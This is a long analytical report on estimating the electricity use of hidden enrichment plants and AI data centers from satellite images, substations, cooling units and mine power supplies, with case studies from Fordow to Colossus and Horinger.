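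The history of the tunnels was hard to determine from those images. Brannan inferred in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* that Fordow had begun as an ordinary military tunnel. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan estimated that work on the enrichment plant began between January 2006 and June 2007.

Iranian documents that Israel later seized linked Fordow to the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program of the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Summary of Report The Fordow Enrichment Plant aka Al Ghadir* cites a plan to make enough weapon-grade uranium there for at least one or two bombs a year.

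The useful electrical evidence about Fordow came from inspectors, after Iran had declared the site. In November 2009 the IAEA reported that the site had a utilities building containing transformers and water chillers. Workers had also installed electrical cables and cabinets but had not connected them. The agency didn't give the transformers' ratings. The plant had no centrifuges yet, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, so the transformers did not mean that it was in use.

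Albright and Faragasso also describe a service structure of unknown function on the mountainside above the centrifuge hall. It was visible for only a few weeks in late 2009, before Iran covered it with earth. An analyst without an image from those weeks could have missed it, and could miss a small transformer yard in the same way.

Inspectors learned more about the plant's purpose from its pipes than from its power supply. On an early visit, they found pipework suited to making weapon-grade uranium. By the next visit, Iran had removed it and was enlarging a space for the bigger feed containers that low-enriched uranium requires. The same centrifuges could make either product using about the same power, so a meter on the incoming cable would not have detected the change.

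### How much power a centrifuge hall needs

A gas centrifuge uses little electricity because its rotor spins in a near vacuum on bearings with very little friction.

Bringing a rotor up to speed takes energy only once. If the rotor has a mass of 2 kg, nearly all of it at the rim, and the rim moves at 330 meters per second, the stored energy is

½ × 2 × 330² = 108,900 joules

That is about 0.03 kilowatt-hours. Three thousand such rotors would store about 90 kilowatt-hours, roughly the capacity of a large electric car's battery. Once the rotors are up to speed, the supply only has to make up for friction, drag and losses in the motors and electronics.

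The hall's total load is the number of centrifuges times the power each one uses. Iran Watch gives Fordow's planned capacity as about 3,000 centrifuges, and Albright and Faragasso count more than 18,400 in the underground plant at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site until 2025. The figures below for power per centrifuge are assumptions and are probably high.

| Assumed power per centrifuge | Fordow, 3,000 machines | Natanz, 18,400 machines |
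|---|---|---|
| 100 watts for the motor and its electronics | 0.3 MW | 1.8 MW |
| 300 watts with cooling, vacuum pumps, ventilation and lighting | 0.9 MW | 5.5 MW |

A comparison with diffusion offers a rough check. Modern centrifuges use around 2% of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same work, so they could match Lanzhou's 100 MW diffusion plant with about 2 MW.

Even if each centrifuge drew 300 watts, it would take 500,000 of them to use 150 MW. That is about 27 times as many as Natanz had underground and far more than a secret enrichment plant would need.

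Fordow's 0.9 MW would require only about 17 amps at 33 kV. A line on wooden poles or one buried cable could supply it, and so could one diesel generator of the kind large data centers keep for backup. At a quarter of a liter of fuel per kilowatt-hour, that generator would burn about 5,400 liters a day, so a 30,000-liter tanker would have to deliver fuel every five or six days. A 150 MW site running on diesel would need 30 such tankers every day.

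Digging the tunnels can take as much power as running the centrifuges. Drills, pumps, lights and ventilation fans may together draw a megawatt or more, so a medium-voltage line to a new portal could be there only to power the excavation. A transmission line with large transformers would be much less likely to be just for construction.

A small load can still have a power supply that is easy to see if the operator isn't trying to hide it. Natanz had electrical equipment above ground, which Israel destroyed on June 13, 2025. Albright and Faragasso think the loss of power probably damaged centrifuges in the halls below. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, later found that Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators.

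The missing equipment supports the view that the old plant isn't running. But it is weaker evidence than the missing power supply at Lanzhou in 1959, because Iran could run a few hundred surviving machines from a truck-sized generator.

### Pickaxe Mountain and a missing description

Another tunnel complex lies two kilometers south of Natanz, under a peak called Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain. Iran announced in 2020 that it was starting an underground centrifuge assembly plant near Natanz, and analysts have watched the excavation since, so the site was never secret in the way Fordow was. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied.

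CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) compares six years of satellite radar images. Undisturbed desert looks dark in these images because it reflects little radar back to the satellite, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. The comparison shows heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026 and then more road activity than at any earlier time.

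Sharper photographs from July 9 and August 9, 2026, showed new concrete on the roads and around the portals, and workers had removed some of the excavated rock. CSIS concludes that Iran had probably moved from digging the tunnels to building inside them. *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Gambrell, 2026) also describes the site as under construction in late July.

Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, because construction continued, security inside the site had not increased and the images showed only construction vehicles. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but CSIS doesn't describe the site's power supply.

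Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) come slightly closer to describing a power supply in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. They suggest that alcoves outside an older tunnel in the same area, dating from 2007, could house utilities, among other things. By August 2025 workers were covering the alcoves and tunnel entrances with thick concrete slabs and soil. They write that Pickaxe itself was not operational as of June 2025, but again describe no power lines or transformers.

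The lack of a reported power supply does not show that the mountain has none. According to Babayani (2026), in *Why Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is a tough target for the US*, much of what outsiders know about the site comes from satellite images, which could easily miss a supply for centrifuges. A buried 33 kV cable from the Natanz area could deliver 5 MW with a voltage drop of only about 0.3%. Contractors could have laid it during six years of road building, when fresh soil along the route would have attracted little notice.

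A 150 MW computing site in the same mountain would need a cable operating at transmission voltage, and its builders would have to bring in large transformers. Analysts could search archived images for a new substation bay or transformer yard within a few tens of kilometers, though they might not find one if the equipment was indoors.

### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon. Satellite images showed thousands of workers, and officials suspected an underground reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program, so either would have broken the agreement.

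After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The State Department announced the following month that the site contained no reactor or extraction plant, either finished or under construction. It judged the tunnels unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor but couldn't rule out that North Korea had intended them for some other nuclear use. A second visit in May 2000 found no significant change.

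The suspicion arose from digging. The department based its published findings on the size and layout of the tunnels, and those findings don't describe a power supply. Good electrical evidence might not have prevented the mistake, since a reactor under construction wouldn't need much power and an extraction plant might never need more than a few megawatts.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a completed tunnel contains a particular kind of plant, then finds no sign of a large power supply. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this should change the estimate. Assume 95% of tunnels without the plant have no visible large supply.

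- If 80% of centrifuge halls also have none, the probability of a centrifuge hall falls only from 50% to 46%.
- If only 20% of 150 MW computing sites have none, because most operators can't hide the whole supply, the probability of such a site falls from 50% to 17%.

The percentages are invented, and a determined operator could raise the 20% by putting the cables and transformers underground. But the two loads differ in size, so it is reasonable to expect a bigger change in the second case.

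The CIA used this kind of negative evidence at secret Soviet sites it called Sensitive Operations Complexes. The agency's *Support Facilities at the Soviet Sensitive Operations Complexes* estimates that an average of 2,310 people lived in each main housing area and 1,030 in the military housing. It concludes that the utilities roughly matched a population of that size and couldn't support large-scale manufacturing.

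At one kilowatt per person, a community of about 3,300 people would use about 3.3 MW. A plant the size of Fordow would add about 27% to that, which could fall within the estimate's margin of error. A 150 MW site would use about 45 times as much power as the community.

### Sites that nobody has found

These cases can't show how often a power supply gives away a hidden site, because nobody knows how many hidden sites there have been. Suppose a government built ten and outsiders found only the four with overhead lines. Someone who studied just those four would conclude that the power supply always exposes a site, although the six with buried cables were still secret. The undiscovered sites are likely to be those with the faintest traces, electrical or otherwise.

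The cases are also a poor basis for concluding that electricity is of little use in finding tunnels, because none of the sites is known to have drawn 150 MW. At Lanzhou and in the Urals, where the plants needed 100 MW or more, analysts learned much more from the power supply.

Records from inside a program can fill some of the gaps. Bukharin could use Russian accounts to check what American intelligence had found by 1965, and the documents seized from Iran corrected the early history of Fordow. Neither source lists everything the government tried to hide, and North Korea has not opened a comparable archive. Kumchang-ri became public through a newspaper report, but intelligence agencies may have investigated many other tunnels and dropped them without telling anyone, so the case can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

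Secrecy on the observers' side also distorts the record. The CIA didn't release the National Photographic Interpretation Center's 1970 report on Dodonovo until 2003, and censors removed many of the dates that would show when analysts noticed each part of the complex. If American agencies have a similar file on Fordow, it could show that a new cable or a delivery of transformers mattered more to the discovery than is publicly known.

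## Estimating the power of known AI data centers from above

For most AI data centers, the owner or the utility publishes at least some power figures, so an analyst can check an estimate made from satellite images against them. This is rarely possible at a secret site. However, the analyst often knows the published figure before studying the images, which makes the check less independent.

### Three substations at Colossus

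The clearest test of estimating power from substations comes from Colossus, a data center in Memphis that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, opened in 2024 in a former appliance factory. An analyst for the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations there in a satellite image from October 19, 2025. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had labeled two of them on an overhead image in July 2024, an existing one to the northeast as 8 MW and a planned one to the northwest as 150 MW. The third, to the southeast, was about the same size as the northwestern one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

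This agrees with the utility's account. MLGW (2025) said in May that xAI was receiving 150 MW, had asked for another 150 MW and would get it through a substation then under construction.

The agreement is weak evidence that anyone can read a substation's capacity from an image. The analyst could compare the southeastern yard with a nearly identical, labeled yard on the same site, which the same utility had approved for the same customer. An observer outside the portal of an underground site would be unlikely to have such a comparison. The test also wasn't blind, because MLGW's statement came five months before the image and Fortune (2025) had reported the second request in January. In a better test, analysts would estimate the capacity of unlabeled yards before seeing the transformer nameplates.

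The megawatts in the comparison are also amounts the utility had agreed to supply, and the transformers may be able to carry more. MLGW reported that 142 MW came through the northwestern substation and 8 MW through the older northeastern one. The simpler explanation for the difference between 142 and 150 is that xAI's approved supply was 150 MW across both substations, though the Federation of American Scientists treats the difference as a sign that image estimates are imprecise.

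The older substation shows how much a substation's capacity can exceed the power it supplies to a data center. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that MLGW would raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by August 2024, but in May 2025 xAI was taking only 8 MW from it. The industrial park has other users, including a steel company and a wastewater plant. Someone who estimated the substation's capacity correctly but assumed that all of it went to xAI would have overestimated xAI's share about sixfold.

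### Power that bypassed the substations

xAI began running Colossus before the grid could supply it. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology site, only 8 MW was available when the data center opened, so the company brought in large portable generators. The next table compares the grid supply with the computing equipment on site, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page in its data center database.

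| Date | Substations | Grid supply | Power capacity of the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Northeastern only | 8–50 MW | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | Northeastern only; northwestern not yet connected | 8–50 MW | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | Northeastern and northwestern | 150 MW | 340 MW |
| October 2025 | All three visible, but southeastern apparently not connected | Probably 150 MW | 268 MW |
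| February 2026 | All three connected | About 300 MW | 340 MW |

In February 2025 the computers could use more than five times as much power as the enlarged northeastern substation could carry, and gas turbines made up the difference. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had permission for 15 turbines, but by April aerial photographs showed 35. At an assumed 12 MW each, they could generate 420 MW, nearly three times what the grid was delivering that spring.

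The turbines stood outside, so anyone with a good image could count them. Inside a mountain they would be hidden, and their fuel supply could be hard to spot too. MLGW says xAI paid for an 8-inch (20 cm) connection to an existing gas main, and a buried pipe of that size is much easier to overlook than a transmission line.

The October 2025 image could instead lead an observer to overestimate the site's grid power. Adding up the three substations would have given about 300 MW. But in September, Epoch AI had noticed that the southeastern substation looked finished but didn't seem to be connected to the building, and construction in the yard was still visible in October. By February 2026, images showed red cables running from it to the data center.

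Even 300 MW was less than the 340 MW the computing equipment could use before cooling. If cooling and other losses added 20–40%, the whole site could draw 408 to 476 MW at its peak. At Epoch AI's usual 60–80% of capacity, its average use would be about 245 to 381 MW. The grid might have covered the average but not the peak. xAI also had other ways to cover a shortfall. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* mentions 150 MW of batteries and a plan to keep some turbines as backup.

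Colossus 2, a newer and larger site in the same city, is a more extreme case. In July 2025, MLGW (2025) reported that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address and nothing to the supercomputer. Two months earlier, MLGW had described a very large substation just west of the building and a gas power station nearby, across the Mississippi border. An observer could reasonably have taken them for the site's power supply.

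xAI had put its own gas turbines across the state line, as Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes. According to Cleanview, an energy-data company, medium-voltage lines carry their output to the data center. Power for 946 MW of computing equipment reached the site without a new transmission connection from the city's utility, although an observer who followed the medium-voltage lines would have come to the turbines.

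### Contracted supply and metered use

A supply agreement sets the most power a customer may draw from the grid, while a meter records how much the customer uses. Utilities seldom publish meter readings for individual customers, but The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* uses copies of xAI's bills for Colossus. The company spent more than $50 million on electricity in 2025, an average of about $4.5 million a month. Its electricity use rose in April, when it appears to have connected fully to the northwestern substation.

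The average load follows from the price. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, an assumed but plausible industrial rate, $4.5 million buys 75 million kilowatt-hours. Spread over the 730 hours in an average month, that is

75,000,000 kWh ÷ 730 h = about 103,000 kW, or 103 MW

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour the average would be 123 MW, and at 7 cents 88 MW. The approved supply was 150 MW for most of the year, so the site probably used well over half of it. That fits Epoch AI's usual 60–80%, though a single site with an assumed price can't confirm the range.

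The bills also leave out the power from the turbines. Epoch AI's figures for the computing equipment average about 280 MW over 2025. With the usual allowances for cooling and idle time, the site would have drawn 200 to 310 MW on average. The grid would have supplied about 30–60% of that, so an inspector with full access to the utility's meters could still have missed half the load.

### Counting the cooling units

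Epoch AI therefore relies more on cooling equipment than on substations. A site has to remove the same heat whether its power comes from a transmission line, a buried cable or an on-site turbine, so counting the cooling units accounts for power from every source.

The method, which Epoch AI describes in its methodology, has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling from an image with pixels of 30 cm or less. Cooling towers usually have a few large fans and get rid of heat by evaporating water. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans.
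2. Estimate the capacity of one unit from the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers. Epoch AI derived the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Multiply by the number of units to get the total cooling capacity, then convert it to the power of the computing equipment, called IT power.
4. Add the power for cooling, lighting and electrical losses to get the power of the whole facility.

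The last two steps use these formulas:

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as lights and power supplies. PUE stands for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a facility's total power use to the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

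Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power would be 191 MW and the total facility power about 230 MW.

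Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity of two sites, including Omaha, and calls its estimates for both near-perfect. At other sites, the model's predictions were 77–118% of less certain values, such as an estimate from the number of chips. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data, and the largest errors were bigger before tuning, so the model could be less accurate at a new site.

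Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 150 MW, that range is 107 to 210 MW. In principle the error could reach a factor of 2 either way, because the same cooling unit removes different amounts of heat depending on temperature and fan speed, and fan speed isn't visible in an ordinary image.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for their size. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kg of air by 10°C. Epoch AI recognized that the estimate was unrealistic because the building was too small.

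Some buildings have no cooling units that Epoch AI can count. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one data center of this type can contain tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects these designs to become less practical as computers produce more heat in the same space.

### Six estimates at Abilene

Epoch AI has the most cross-checks for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where six estimates of each building's total power range from 139 to 190 MW. They include published capacities and results from Epoch AI's own cooling and chip models. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building. It also names the site's substations as a source of power estimates, but doesn't specify in its methodology which of the six, if any, came from them.

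The site's substations give a rough estimate of the power available to each building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and enlarged in 2024, and a newer one of 1 GW. If both serve the eight buildings, they provide 1,200 ÷ 8 = 150 MW for each, 2% more than Epoch AI's figure.

That close match supports the idea that developers size substations close to their planned load, but it doesn't show that an analyst could have estimated 1 GW from the equipment in the yard. The Information also gives a planned capacity of 1.2 GW for the site, and engineers would have sized the substations to suit that plan. The ratings probably came from documents too, since Epoch AI cites a contractor's description of the substations.

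An estimate from an earlier image would have been less accurate. In September 2025 only the 200 MW substation was ready. Epoch AI judged it sufficient for the first two buildings, but also estimated that they had a combined 206 MW of computing equipment and a combined peak draw of 294 MW. The substation might have covered their average use, and gas turbines beside them could have supplied the rest. Dividing 200 MW by two buildings would have given 100 MW each, about a third below the estimated peak draw per building.

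A building's exterior also doesn't reliably show whether the computers inside are running. On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked there than at the first two. On April 22, Oracle, which owns the chips, announced that 200 MW was in operation, enough for only two buildings. Counting every finished building in March would have put the working capacity at 412 MW instead of 206 MW.

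In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This matches the IT power figure that Epoch AI had used, but Epoch AI's figure came from Crusoe, the site's developer. Oracle's statement is good evidence for the companies' numbers, but we can learn little from it about what satellite images alone could have revealed.

Company statements can be wrong. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from April 3 showed parts of the foundations still unfinished, and that the steel was only nearing completion around August.

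### A substation check at Horinger

Analysts have fewer documents to work with in China, so Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, more closely resembles a hidden site, although Huawei has announced it publicly. Ben Cottier published a report on it in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the report shows that Horinger has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

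*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment on four buildings, three of them in operation, and estimated a capacity of 286 MW. Epoch AI then compared this estimate with figures of 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

The 286 MW is probably total facility power, because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings, and the ratio of the two, 1.32, is within the usual range for peak PUE. If so, the substation figure is only 6% above the cooling estimate, a much closer match than observers should normally expect.

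The 304 MW figure may be installed capacity, since it equals the figure for the earlier yard with two 160 MVA transformers. With only two such transformers, the site would have a firm capacity of just 152 MW and little reserve once all four buildings were working. If the substation also supplied the northern part of the campus, which lacks the dense cooling typical of AI, the match would be partly luck. Xataka doesn't say whether the figure came from an image or a document, so the Horinger case doesn't show how well an analyst can estimate a Chinese substation's capacity from above, especially since many are indoors.

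The generators are harder to interpret because backup capacity often matches a data center's peak power but can be much lower at the largest AI sites. At the same ratio of 1.32, the three working buildings, with 170 MW of IT power, would draw about 225 MW at their peak, so the 230 MW of generators would be enough for three buildings but not for four.

Images of the cooling towers also showed when the buildings started operating, which images of transformers can't show. Some satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI saw these smears over Building 1 in June 2025 and over Building 4 in May 2026. In March 2026 it had seen water vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, where a crane was still in place. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes fan smears and parked cars as strong evidence that two buildings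 at that site were operating.

### From megawatts to chips

A limit on AI development would probably restrict computing capacity, so an inspector who knew the megawatts would still have to convert them into chips. Epoch AI uses this formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the rest of each server. IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For a 700-watt H100, Patel and Nishball's figures imply a server overhead of about 1.82. Each chip therefore accounts for

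700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = about 1,450 watts

At that rate, 150 MW of IT power would run about 103,000 H100s. A substation supplies the whole facility, so an analyst who started from a total load of 150 MW would first have to divide by a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, leaving enough IT power for only 74,000 to 86,000 H100s.

The bigger problem is that the analyst may not know which chips a site uses. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how much computing different sites get per megawatt.

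| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, with Huawei Ascend chips | 170 MW | 81,000 | About 480 |
| Colossus in February 2025, with Nvidia H100 and H200 chips | 278 MW | 200,000 | About 720 |
| Colossus 2, with Nvidia B200 and B300 chips | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | About 1,180 |
| Abilene, with Nvidia B200 and B300 chips | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | About 1,240 |

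At these rates, 150 MW of IT power could correspond to between 71,000 and 186,000 H100-equivalents. This 2.6-fold range would remain even if the power figure were exact. Including the cooling model's error, a factor of 1.4, widens the range to about 64,000 to 206,000, if the two errors are independent and combine as they did for the transformer yard.

For declared sites, Epoch AI narrows down which chips are installed using the data center's owner, the chips that company has bought and the site's opening date. It assumes about three months between sale and installation. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 used Nvidia B200s. For Horinger, it used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Sales records would be much less useful for a secret site, whose operator might have bought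 chips through front companies or reported them as installed elsewhere.

Empty racks are another source of error, because cooling and electrical equipment may be installed before the computers. Epoch AI applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76% to the buildings at Horinger. Without that correction, its estimate of the computing there would be about a third higher.

Estimating power from chips is more reliable than estimating chips from power. An analyst who knows the number and type of chips can get a good estimate of the power they need from their data sheets, and Epoch AI trusts this method more than its cooling model. Musk had published a breakdown of the chips at Colossus, and Epoch AI estimated that the site had 230,000 chips and used 340 MW. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, later gave figures of over 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW. Both sets of figures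 depend on what companies chose to disclose, and an analyst studying a closed underground site from outside would have no such disclosure to start from.

### When the cooling units are inside a mountain

Moving the computers underground removes the main evidence behind these estimates. The operator could put chillers in a cavern and send the heat out in water, leaving no fans to count and no moving blades to show the site is working. Construction images would no longer show the foundations, from which the Federation of American Scientists thinks an analyst can sometimes tell how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Backup generators could be underground too.

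The loss in precision may be smaller than it seems. For the yard with two 160 MVA transformers, the upper limit was 3.3 times the lower one. A similar calculation from cooling equipment, allowing for a building that may be only half full, gives a ratio of about 2.8, because that method also measures installed equipment rather than use.

A more serious problem is that analysts may be unable to check one estimate against another. Epoch AI caught its error in Wisconsin because it could see the size of the building, and at Horinger it could compare a substation with cooling towers and generators. If the site is inside a mountain, the analyst may see only the substation. The volume of excavated rock could set a rough limit on the size of the halls, unless the operator had hauled the rock away or reused an old mine.

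The heat still has to leave, and measuring it could be more informative than counting fans. A 150 MW site that warmed its cooling water by 10°C would need about 3.6 cubic meters of water a second. Anyone who could measure the flow and the rise in temperature could calculate the heat directly:

heat in MW = flow in m³/s × temperature rise in °C × 4.2

With a 10% error in each measurement, the result would be within about 14%. It would measure the site's actual load at that moment instead of its capacity, and would include power from hidden generators that turned into heat inside the mountain. The water could be hard to access, since an operator could discharge it through several outlets or deep below the surface of a lake.

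Air cooling would be harder to conceal. Removing 150 MW of heat with air that warms by 15°C would take more than 8,000 cubic meters of air a second, and at 10 meters per second the shafts would need a total opening of about 830 square meters. Evaporative towers on the surface would be smaller, but they would expose the evidence that Epoch AI uses. At the Omaha rate of 15 MW per fan, an observer would see about ten fans, each 5.5 meters across.

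## Sharing a supply with mines, cryptocurrency farms and power stations

A substation outside a mountain may belong to a mine, which would also have portals, ventilation shafts, truck traffic and heaps of excavated rock. Teague and colleagues describe off-grid data centers hidden in mines, whose builders pass off the construction as mining. They think it would be even easier to disguise one as an ordinary industrial building. An operator who used a working mine could also share its power supply without raising suspicion.

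### How much power mines and smelters draw

Some mines draw as much power as a 150 MW computing site, or more. Kamoa-Kakula, a copper complex in the Democratic Republic of Congo, has underground mines, mills and a smelter. In a forecast reprinted by African Mining Market, its co-owner Ivanhoe Mines put the complex's power needs at 208 MW for December 2025 and 347 MW for December 2028. Kipushi, a smaller mine in the same country, produces zinc and probably draws no more than 20 MW, since African Review's *Ivanhoe Mines upgrades on-site power supply* reports that backup generators of that capacity can keep it running.

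In South Australia, a 275 kV line supplies about 100 MW to two mines, Carrapateena and Prominent Hill, according to ElectraNet's *New electricity infrastructure powering SA mines*. Cryptocurrency farms can use as much power. The American company TeraWulf had 245 MW of bitcoin-mining capacity at its Lake Mariner site in New York State in September 2025 (TeraWulf, 2025).

The load of Oyu Tolgoi, a copper and gold mine in Mongolia, has to be inferred. In August 2020 the mine began taking 1.3 MW from a new 220 kV line, while the rest of its power came from China. *Oyutolgoi started receiving some power from Mongolia* (Oyun-Erdene, 2020) gives the 1.3 MW as 1% of the mine's consumption. That implies a total of about 130 MW, or anywhere from 87 to 260 MW if the 1% is rounded. A 220 kV circuit can carry several hundred megawatts, so the new line was almost idle and would have been a poor basis for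 estimating the mine's load.

| Site | Power | Basis of the figure | Compared with the reference sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipushi | Up to about 20 MW | Backup that can keep the mine running | Up to twice 10 MW |
| Carrapateena and Prominent Hill | About 100 MW | Supply for both mines | Two thirds of 150 MW |
| Oyu Tolgoi, 2020 | About 130 MW | Inferred from a percentage | Slightly below 150 MW |
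| Kamoa-Kakula, December 2025 | 208 MW | Company forecast | 1.4 times 150 MW |
| Lake Mariner bitcoin farm, September 2025 | 245 MW | Capacity in service | 1.6 times 150 MW |
| Aluminum smelter producing 600,000 tonnes a year | About 960 MW | Calculated at 14 MWh per tonne | Just under 1 GW |

None of these figures is a meter reading, and an analyst checking a real mine would often have nothing better.

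### What a mine uses its power for

In many metal mines, the largest user of electricity is the mill, which grinds ore to a powder so that the valuable minerals can be separated from the rest. Engineers estimate the energy for grinding with Bond's formula:

energy per tonne = 10 × W × (1/√P − 1/√F)

W is the work index, a measure of the ore's hardness in kilowatt-hours per tonne. F and P describe the size of the particles before and after grinding, in micrometers: 80% of the material is smaller than F at the start and smaller than P at the end. If W is 14, grinding from 10 millimeters to 0.1 millimeters takes

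10 × 14 × (1/√100 − 1/√10,000) = 12.6 kWh per tonne

Crushers, pumps, the separation process and motor losses add to this, so 22 kWh per tonne is a reasonable figure for a whole mill.

The other loads depend on simple mechanics. Lifting a tonne of ore 800 meters takes about 2.2 kWh, or 2.9 kWh with a hoist that is 75% efficient. Pumps have to lift groundwater the same distance. The power of a ventilation fan is the airflow times the pressure it has to overcome, divided by the fan's efficiency. For an imaginary mine 800 meters deep that produces 8 million tonnes of ore a year, the loads might be:

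| Use | Assumption | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| Milling | 22 kWh per tonne | 20.1 MW |
| Ventilation | 800 cubic meters of air a second at 3,000 pascals | 3.2 MW |
| Hoisting | All ore comes up the shaft | 2.7 MW |
| Pumping | 200 liters of water a second | 2.1 MW |
| Total | About 31 kWh per tonne | 28.1 MW |

Real mines differ in how much of this work is electric. At Olympic Dam, BHP's large underground copper mine in South Australia, an electric shaft lifts 75% of the material, according to Australian Mining Review's *Olympic Dam*. BHP is also testing electric and battery-powered equipment there. A mine that replaces diesel vehicles with battery ones will use more electricity without producing more ore.

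A mine's load varies in ways that a computing load usually doesn't. The hoist motor speeds up and slows down with each trip, often every few minutes. Miners commonly blast between shifts, and the fans may then run harder to clear the fumes. Operators can delay pumping until night, when electricity is cheaper, if the mine can store enough water. But the mill normally runs day and night, and in this example it accounts for about 70% of the load. A sensor on the line might therefore record a load almost as steady as a data center's.

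An analyst could learn more when the mill stops. Mills need new linings every few months, and the work can take several days. In the example, the load should then fall from 28 MW to about 8 MW. If the line instead carried 45 MW before the stop and 25 MW during it, something other than the mill would be using a lot of power. An operator who expected this test could switch off the computers whenever the mill stopped, losing only a few days of computing each time.

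Unplanned outages are harder to prepare for. In October 2024 a storm damaged transmission lines in South Australia and cut power to the Olympic Dam mine. WattClarity's *Olympic Dam now offline* (2024) reports that an energy analyst pointed out the resulting change in forecasts of the state's electricity demand. In a country that publishes such data, an analyst can use the sudden drop in demand when a line fails to estimate the total load it supplied, including any undeclared load. The analyst would then have to compare that estimate with what the mine should have been using.

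### How much room a mine's supply leaves

Suppose a mine has two 60 MVA transformers and documents that show it needs 45 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, its firm capacity is 57 MW and its installed capacity is 114 MW. The room for another load is

57 − 45 = 12 MW within firm capacity

114 − 45 = 69 MW if the operator gives up the spare transformer

Using Epoch AI's method and the usual allowances for cooling, 12 MW would run about 6,000 to 7,000 H100s, and 69 MW about 34,000 to 40,000. Even 12 MW is enough for one of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart imagine working together on a single model.

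A mine has good reasons to keep a spare transformer. Without power, pumps stop, the workings can flood, and people underground lose ventilation. Smelters have even less time. During a statewide blackout in 2016, Olympic Dam came within ten minutes of molten metal freezing in its smelter, according to AdelaideAZ's *BHP seeks guarantees after 2016 hit at Olympic Dam*.

But an operator could use the spare capacity for computing without putting the mine at much risk. If one transformer failed, automatic switches could disconnect the computers within a fraction of a second, leaving the other transformer to supply the mine's 45 MW. The training run would resume later from its last saved state. An analyst should therefore treat 69 MW, not 12 MW, as the upper limit on the computing load.

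Those figures also assume the analyst knows the transformers' ratings. With the 25% error used earlier for ratings estimated from images, each transformer could be rated anywhere from 45 to 75 MVA. The room within firm capacity would then be between zero and about 26 MW, and the room without a reserve would be between about 41 and 98 MW.

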